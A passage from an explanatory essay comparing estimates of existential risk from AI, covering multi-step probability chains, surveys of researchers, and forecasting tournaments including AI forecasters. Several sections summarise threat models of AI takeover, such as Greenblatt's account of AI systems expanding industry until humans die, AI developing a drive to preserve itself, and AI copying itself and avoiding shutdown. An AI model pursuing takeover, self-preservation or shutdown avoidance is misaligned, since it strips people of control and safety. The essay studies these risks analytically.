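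| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist gives each of the four survival stories a 50% chance, which leaves a 6.25% risk of destruction. The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Their arguments make 90% confidence in every story look unreasonable, but a smaller increase in optimism also takes the risk below 5%. Someone who gives each story a 60% chance gets 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The result also depends on the number of stories. If alignment and oversight were counted as a single story with a 50% chance, the moderate optimist's risk would double to 12.5%.

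(There is also a slip in the arithmetic. For someone who gives every story between 5% and 25%, Cappelen and colleagues report a risk of roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316.)

Their figures cover a few thousand years, which makes them hard to compare with anyone else's. Over that long, even excellent oversight may not be enough. Suppose it lets through a constant 0.1% risk of destruction each year. The risk over a decade is about 1%, but over a thousand years it is 63%:

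1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The philosophers add that the annual risk would fluctuate, because AI would sometimes gain new capabilities before there were safety methods for them. They accept that AI could help make AI safer, but think that enough dangerous periods would eventually lead to disaster.

Their definition of survival is also unusual. It excludes futures in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices, but includes ones in which AI holds political power and leaves people much freedom in their private lives. Carlsmith would probably count most of those futures as catastrophes if humans had not chosen them and could not reverse them.

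### From takeover to extinction

Some people estimate the chance of an AI takeover instead. Multiplying that by the chance that a takeover would lead to human extinction gives a figure for extinction. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, his colleague Ryan Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that humans die out if AI takes over, and Shlegeris mostly agrees with this.

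0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75%, or about 9%

The 9% is numerically close to Hubinger's "more than 10%" for the next decade, but it covers a longer period. It is the chance that a takeover happens within ten years, the period Shlegeris used, and leads to extinction within the following 300 years, the period Greenblatt used. Greenblatt expects most of the deaths within a few years of a takeover, but thinks full extinction could take much longer.

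He also estimates that about half of the people now alive would die in a takeover, on average across the ways it could go. Multiplied by Shlegeris's 35%, that gives a person picked at random a 17.5% chance of dying from a takeover that begins in the next ten years, which is twice the risk of extinction.

Greenblatt's 25% also rests on a chain of steps. He expects that AI systems in control of the world would expand their industry until it killed humans as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans, unless the systems had some reason to keep people alive. Even a slight motive might be enough, because keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources that the AIs could eventually reach.

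He puts the chance that such a motive exists at about 85%, either because the AI itself cares a little or because some other powerful party, possibly an alien civilisation, would reward it for sparing humans. He gives a 20% chance that the motive would not be enough, for instance because AIs in an industrial race with each other could not accept the delay. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive protects people. After allowing for stronger motives and slower expansion, he puts extinction from industrial growth at 15%. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want humans dead and 5% for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of about a quarter.

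Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and one of his inputs matters far more than the rest. A reader replied that he couldn't give more than 10 to 15% to the AI caring "even a little". If Greenblatt's 85% is replaced with 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, a slight motive would protect humans in only about 10% of takeovers. Extinction would then follow in about 90% of them, and Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover would imply a risk of extinction above 30%. No experiment on present systems can settle a question about rewards from aliens, so the 9% deserves much less trust than the takeover figure it comes from.

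### How the method can mislead

A common complaint is that adding steps makes any disaster look unlikely. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step tends to lower the total whether or not it adds a real obstacle. If someone thinks each of five steps is 90% likely to go wrong, multiplying them gives 59%, and at 80% each the result is 33%. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which Yudkowsky calls the "multiple stage fallacy".

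As a check, Carlsmith tried a version with three steps:

0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 4.6%

The two answers are nearly the same, but this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and admits that he was used to thinking in six steps. He also points out that a short argument can rely on unstated conditions that a longer one would spell out.

A long chain doesn't have to end in a low number. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026) works through a list of eleven beliefs from Liron Shapira, who hosts the Doom Debates show. Each belief, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" or "Intelligence yields moral goodness", would be a reason not to expect doom. The essay's author considers several of them implausible and ends with 42.2% after all eleven steps, an average of about 92% per step. Having many steps biases the result downwards only if the person filling them in avoids numbers near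 100%.

Correlation between steps is a more serious difficulty. In Bentham's Bulldog's chain, present training methods and better research each have a 30% chance of failing, which makes 9% for both. Now suppose that alignment is either easy or hard, with equal probability. If it is easy, neither approach fails; if it is hard, each fails 60% of the time. Either approach taken alone still fails 30% of the time, but the chance that both fail is twice as high:

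0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 18%

His total would then be 5.2%. Multiplying the steps is still valid as long as the chance that research fails is estimated *given* that present methods have failed. That chance is 60% in this example because the first failure is evidence that the problem is hard. He says that his numbers are conditional in this way, but people find it difficult to imagine living in a world where the earlier steps have already gone badly, and Carlsmith lists this among the biases he worries about.

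Success at one step can also make failure at another more likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city in 2030. With no deaths to prompt a ban, research continues, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. Because better oversight can make a ban less likely, an estimate would be too optimistic if it raised the chance of oversight working but left the chance of a ban unchanged.

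Small changes to the inputs compound as well. If Carlsmith had chosen every probability ten percentage points lower, or ten higher with the last one capped at 100%, his results would have been:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 = 1.6%

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 = 12.7%

Few people could justify putting step 3 at 40% rather than 50%, yet the higher total is about eight times the lower one. Carlsmith's own low and high guesses gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he reports that even his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% with his mood. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing from a difference between 5% and 10% in such calculations.

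When the inputs are uncertain, the average risk can also be much higher than the typical risk. Suppose the moderate optimist gives each survival story 50% only because she can't tell whether the right figure is 10% or 90%. If the four figures are independent, there are sixteen equally likely combinations. Her average risk is 6.25%, but the median is below 1%, and about two-thirds of the average comes from the one combination in which all four figures are 10%. If the four figures are instead either all 10% or all 90%, with equal probability, her average risk rises to 33%.

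In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay on this kind of uncertainty, Bates warns that the essay's most radical results hold only under specific assumptions about structure. Bates thinks the chance that alignment is easy is the best early way to tell a low-risk world from a high-risk one. The example with 6.25% and 33% supports both points, because the difficulty of alignment is a shared cause that would make several stories succeed or fail together.

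Many authors also adjust the product afterwards, and the adjustment can outweigh the chain. The author with the eleven beliefs averaged his 42.2% with the forecast of superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, and gave them 60% of the weight:

0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

A year earlier he published a figure of 3.38%, although his chain of steps came to 37.5%. Under the new method that older chain would have given 15.5%, so only about two points of the fourteen-point rise to 17.42% reflect a change in his beliefs about the steps. He concedes that the 60% weight he now gives the superforecasters is "largely arbitrary". With the 80% weight he says he gave them the year before, his total would be 9.1%. If he kept the 60% but averaged the logarithms of the odds, another common way to combine forecasts, it would be 4.9%. The total varies so much with these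 choices that the two decimal places in 17.42% are hard to take seriously.

### Technical steps and human ones

The steps differ in whether they depend mainly on the technology or on what people do about it.

| Chain | Mainly technical | Both | Mainly human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Building APS systems; the usefulness of systems that plan | Safe systems being harder to build than tempting unsafe ones; damage growing into disempowerment | Deploying risky systems despite earlier accidents |
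| Bentham's Bulldog | Present training methods; alignment research; the AI's ability to kill everyone | Whether anyone builds superintelligent agents | Shutting the AI down after a near miss |
| Bengio | Human-level AI within a decade | AI, or people using it, attacking humanity | Holding off the attacks |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Technical plateau; alignment | Oversight | Cultural plateau |

(Carlsmith's last step isn't in the table because it is a value judgement about how bad disempowerment would be.)

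Expectations about how people will respond greatly reduce the lower estimates. Without the 60% chance of a shutdown, Bentham's Bulldog's estimate would be 6.5% instead of 2.6%. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives only a 30% chance on nearly the same question, whether humans could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it in time. Its author chose that figure even after becoming more hopeful over the past year, because the accidents of 2026 showed that dangers may appear gradually and that companies and governments pay attention when they do. Using 30% at that step would raise Bentham's Bulldog's total to 4.5%.

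In Carlsmith's chain, someone could accept all of the judgements about how hard it is to build safe systems and disagree only about steps 4 and 5, where warnings and attempts at containment matter most. At 90% for each of those two, the result is three times Carlsmith's:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 16%

Halving the chance that safe systems are much harder to build would halve Carlsmith's 5% total, and so would halving the chance that companies deploy dangerous systems anyway. Both steps are necessary, so the full 5% depends on each, and these figures don't divide the risk into a technical share and a human share.

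The chains are even less informative about disasters in which AI does what its owners want. Carlsmith excludes cases where AI gives power to the wrong people. He describes his total as a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because such systems could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario of solar panels replacing farmland, no system has to seek power against its owner's wishes, so the scenario adds nothing to Carlsmith's 5% or the blogger's 2.6%, however likely it is. A low figure from either chain is therefore no evidence against Critch's view that most of the danger comes from failures of coordination.

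## What surveys of researchers report

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023. AI Impacts emailed everyone it could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. Of those it reached, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

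### A median of 5% and a mean of 14.4%

Each respondent got two questions about extinction. One, given to everyone, assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was chosen at random from three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

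| What the question covered | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

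On the 100-year question the mean is almost three times the median. Nobody can answer less than zero, but a pessimist can go far above 5%, and a few such answers pull the mean up. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 70%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The mean is much higher:

(0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 + 5 + 10 + 20 + 30 + 70) / 10 = 14.4%

These invented answers have the same median and mean as the real ones, and four in ten are 10% or higher, close to the real 41%. Without the 70% answer, the mean would drop to 8.2%, but the median would still be 5%.

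The median better represents a typical researcher's view. The mean is the overall risk if one respondent is picked at random and that person's probability is used. The claim "AI researchers put the risk at 14%" reports the mean, and most respondents gave a lower number.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". In March 2026 the creator of a Manifold prediction market on the results, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), was still waiting for them. The respondents to the 2023 survey had seen none of the progress of the past three years.

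*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed, and neither question measures p(doom). A researcher who puts the risk at 1% might favour a slowdown, while one who puts it at 30% might oppose it because she expects less careful developers to ignore it.

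### How the wording changes the answer

There is something wrong with the answers about human inability to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Yet the people who got this narrower question gave higher answers, with twice the median. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors:

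(19.4 − 16.2) / √(26²/661 + 23²/1321) ≈ 2.7

The most likely reason is that naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of error in 1983 and called it the conjunction fallacy. It is a serious problem for using the survey to divide the risk by cause. Subtracting the loss-of-control answers from the general ones should give the risk from everything else, such as people deliberately using AI to kill, but the result is negative.

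The "extremely bad" question assumes that the machines exist, which should raise the risk, but its mean is the lowest in the table. Perhaps people assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Questions about dates show an even larger effect. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when all *occupations*, instead of all *tasks*, could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Grace and her colleagues can't explain the gap, and they treat such differences as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

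The medians for extinction are steadier, which is AI Impacts' main reason for trusting them. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But the medians for extinction didn't change between 2022 and 2023 even though respondents moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier, which makes the stability less reassuring. A comment on Manifold suggests that people use 5% as a placeholder for "small but non-negligible", which would also keep the median stable.

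Respondents who answer 5% might also mean a far smaller probability. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates lowered their estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a millionfold after seeing examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies in the FAQ that a researcher who really meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that people who have thought about the subject at length give similar or higher answers. Her reply addresses careless rounding, but some respondents may have had no stable number in mind until they were asked.

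In the October 2025 journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues list other surveys of researchers, which produced different figures. In a 2019 survey of 524 machine learning researchers, the median answer to the five-outcome question was 2% for "extremely bad". In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The linguists' answers can't be turned into a p(doom), because a person can call an event plausible at 1% or at 50%.

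### Who answers

Since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond, the results could in principle be badly skewed. If all the nonrespondents thought the risk was zero, the median for everyone contacted would also be zero.

Grace gives good reasons to doubt anything so extreme. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered a question reached the end, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. About 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many respondents could have been safety campaigners. The strongest reason is that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median of 5%.

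This protects the median better than the mean. If a tenth of the respondents were enthusiasts whose answers averaged 60% (a hypothetical figure), they would account for 6 percentage points of the 14.4% mean.

Those who had thought about the subject a lot had a somewhat higher median, 9%. Thinking may make people more worried, or worried people may do more thinking, and the survey can't separate the two. (The 2024 paper also states that 71% of this group put extremely bad outcomes above 10%. That can't be right, because another table in the same appendix gives the group a median of 5% for those outcomes.)

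*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Most of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. Some may come from the two years between the surveys and from the word "unimpeded", which the Harvard version added and which could have led people to ignore countermeasures.

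These results don't show how many researchers expect everyone to die. AI Impacts' direct questions ask about extinction and disempowerment together, and Grace says there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the answers. A headline that reports a "5% risk of extinction" therefore overstates what respondents said.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' estimates of the risk. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about ten (9%) were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded the work. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements and did not give probabilities.

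Their answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself, and they wanted developers to proceed more cautiously.

These tendencies overlap. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can dismiss the 50% estimates and still want somebody to work on the problem.

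Field also tested how well respondents knew AI safety terms. Only 21% knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AIs with almost any goal would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", which covers methods of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% thought a misbehaving AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest.

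Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which, when squared, means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. It is also unclear whether familiarity reduces scepticism, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and the few safety researchers in the sample were both well read and worried.

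Field's own experiment is a better test of whether sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the arguments to them. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three were warnings about technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field found no statistically significant difference between the passages. This gives no support to the idea that explaining the arguments would persuade sceptics, but respondents read for only five minutes, and with about 20 people per passage the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

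All but one or two of the nine statements concern what AI will be like or how seriously to take it, and none concerns races between companies. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, some respondents raised human causes themselves. One said the misconception was that the risk comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society". Another was more worried about "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

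### The safety leaders of February 2026

People who work full-time on AI risk give higher figures than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of the field, surveyed the people due to attend. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 respondents agreed to make their answers public.

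The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. Nine people, or 15%, answered 70% or more. Half of the respondents gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

The question did not mention AI, so the 25% is not strictly a p(doom). Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but a nuclear war or a pandemic unrelated to AI would also count. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. Some didn't count a future in which AIs are in charge but human values still shape events. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which "may not in itself mean that the future will be bad".

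The organisers warned that the sample probably leans towards people who already thought these risks deserved attention. They are surely right, since few people who put the danger at 1% choose to work on it full-time. The gap between this median and AI Impacts' 5% is therefore poor evidence either that expertise raises p(doom) or that the specialists are wrong.

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize power, scored highest, at +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. "Better futures" work, which aims to improve the long-run future beyond mere survival, scored +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14, a slight preference for less work. Nearly all of that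 preference came from people who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more work on misaligned AI takeover.

The average of −0.14 is also fragile. The 59 answers sum to about −8, so the average would have been positive if nine people had answered one step higher.

The question was about additional effort, so the answers depend on how much work others are already doing and how much difference more would make. They don't show that these leaders think a human takeover is likelier than an AI takeover. Suppose a respondent gives an AI takeover a 20% chance and a human takeover 5%, and a thousand people are working on the first and fifty on the second. If she therefore thinks adding ten researchers to each would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 0.01 percentage points and that of a human takeover by 0.05, she will ask for more work on human takeover, even though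 she considers it only a quarter as likely. One respondent said their answers focused on which problems seemed most neglected.

The same caution applies to the choice of sub-fields. Respondents could pick up to three of 14 that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research came tenth, with 15% choosing it. The leading choices all involve persuading institutions, but picking them does not necessarily mean agreeing with Critch. Someone who believes that misaligned AI is the entire danger could also choose advocacy, because a law might stop companies from building a system that no one knows how to align.

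Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organisers gathered these opinions. He thought they had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central figures in that cluster promoting work on human takeover, and then presented the poll results as agreement among the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also found the question about effort confusing, because some people may have assumed that total effort was fixed and more for one danger meant less for another, while others may have voted to expand everything.

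The organisers accepted part of this. They confirmed that the agenda and some of the most popular memos stressed human takeover, and that some attendees had seen them before answering. But they said they had highlighted particular memos only at first and soon ranked them by attendees' votes. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading any memos, though they lacked full data on this. Comparing early and late answers could show whether the memos affected the results, but not whether the choice of invitees did. Until someone makes that comparison, the +0.78 is best read as the priority of one influential network.

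### Surveys that asked about causes

Two surveys published in 2021 came closer to asking how the risk divides. For one, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first was how likely the future is to be far less valuable than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%. The second was how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

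The two figures can't be added together, because if a misaligned system ruins the future and more research would have prevented it, that disaster counts under both. The first question also mixes technical and human failure, since people do too little research, often because they are in a hurry. Neither question covers harm from AI systems that obey their operators. A commenter on the results noted that three earlier anonymous surveys with somewhat similar questions had produced notably lower estimates, so these 44 respondents may have been unusually worried for their time.

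In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the explanation. The scenarios included takeover by a superintelligence, war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Because the question separates the cause from the size of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 2% can compare answers directly with someone who puts it at 80%. Of the 135 researchers approached, 75 replied. They disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, and most had little confidence in their own estimates. Neither Field nor the summit's organisers repeated the exercise.

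Later evidence comes from the AI Impacts survey of 2023, though it covers concern rather than probability. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 73%, as did authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, the spread of false information came first, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh, and AIs with the wrong goals gradually taking over human decisions came tenth. A researcher can find the spread of false information extremely worrying without believing that it will kill anyone.

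## What forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters report

Unlike surveys, forecasting tournaments give people a reason to answer carefully, because the organisers score each prediction against what happens and reward those who do best. Superforecasters consider extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts do. How much to trust their estimates depends on whether their skill at ordinary predictions carries over to an event that has never happened.

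### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, so a perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Ana and Ben, two imaginary forecasters, predict three events:

| Event | Did it happen? | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
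|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government wins the election | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| The central bank cuts rates | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| The two sides agree a ceasefire | No | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.19 |

Ana wins, although she did worse on the ceasefire. For comparison, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that the best AI model in its sample scored 0.101 and that superforecasters still did better.

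The formula rewards honesty. If Ana thinks an event is 70% likely, she can expect a better average score by saying 70% than by saying 100%:

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30

That incentive disappears when the question is about extinction. Suppose Ana puts the risk by 2100 at 10%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score her. If it survives, she gets a penalty of 0.01 for answering 10% and no penalty for answering 0%. A contestant who wants to win should therefore say 0% whatever she believes.

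One way around this problem is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In trials on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI because there is so little evidence. The second became doubtful once the first large tournament published its medians, because later contestants can copy them. Also, a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% but expects everyone else to say 0.4% will score best by saying 0.4%.

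### The persuasion tournament of 2022

That tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone at first, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

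The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the published graph.

The tournament also asked about the risk of at least a tenth of the world's population dying within five years, which Ezra Karger of the Institute calls "catastrophic risk" in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The median forecasts for an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 were 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among AI experts. Both groups evidently thought most such catastrophes would leave survivors.

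Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was meant to produce a consensus by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill. The two groups did not reach one. The Institute's report says that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and with money on offer for persuading others.

### Why argument failed to close the gap

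In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Over eight weeks the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their figures, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from policymakers and the public after GPT-4, which made them more hopeful about the human response.

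These figures are for "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which the study defined more narrowly than many people define doom. It counted only extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. Permanent disempowerment without such a collapse would not count.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The groups were also fairly close when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of disasters, including a halved population and widespread misery. The sceptics gave 30% and the worried participants 40%.

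The worried group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The two groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

This reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps and preferred to wait for demonstrations. This is sensible on most subjects, because long arguments often fail, but it will produce a low estimate for any danger that isn't demonstrated before it occurs.

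The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following peers may be reasonable, because trusted colleagues might have learned something new, but it could also keep a group's views from changing if everyone waits for someone else to change first.

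The study included only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common either view is. It is better evidence that more discussion won't resolve the disagreement.

### AI systems as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each week, four leading models each do their own web research and estimate the chances of various disasters, and the Institute reports the median. The table compares the first results, from the Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with human forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, though the wording of the questions varied slightly.

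| Forecasters | Date | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts in the persuasion tournament | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the Institute's regular panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models in AIRO | September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Harford reports the AI forecast for 2050 as less than 5%, but the launch announcement gave 6%. The forecast may have fallen by the time he looked, or he may have made a mistake, since his figure for catastrophe from any cause, 8.5%, is the same as at the launch. The Institute wrongly describes Dario Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction "within the next few decades". He didn't specify extinction or a deadline.

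The four AI models behind the median disagreed somewhat. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The four forecasts are also not independent, since two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic.

AIRO's figures are also close to the AI experts' 2022 medians at all three dates. The models may be partly repeating those medians, which have been public since 2023 and are easy for models that search the web to find, though the match could be a coincidence. If they are repeating them, their agreement with the experts adds little evidence.

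AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms are its more promising part. The models estimate the chance that AI incidents will pass various thresholds of deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. If AI causes billion-dollar losses much more often than the models predict, readers will know to distrust the models before anything worse happens.

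It is less clear whether such a lesson still holds for much larger disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how scientists estimate the risk from giant asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, which works because the same physics applies to both. Nobody knows of a comparable rule connecting a costly cyberattack with an AI takeover, and an AI that could defeat all human resistance might be fundamentally different from today's systems.

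The case for listening to AI forecasters depends on their recent improvement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Institute's test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from individuals working largely alone. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair, and the Institute itself lists the age of the human scores as a caveat.

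A newer contest, on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids that problem. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had won by about 20 points. AI systems now seem roughly as good as skilled humans at questions that resolve soon, but their forecasts for 2100, like everyone else's, are untested.

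### How wrong superforecasters were about AI

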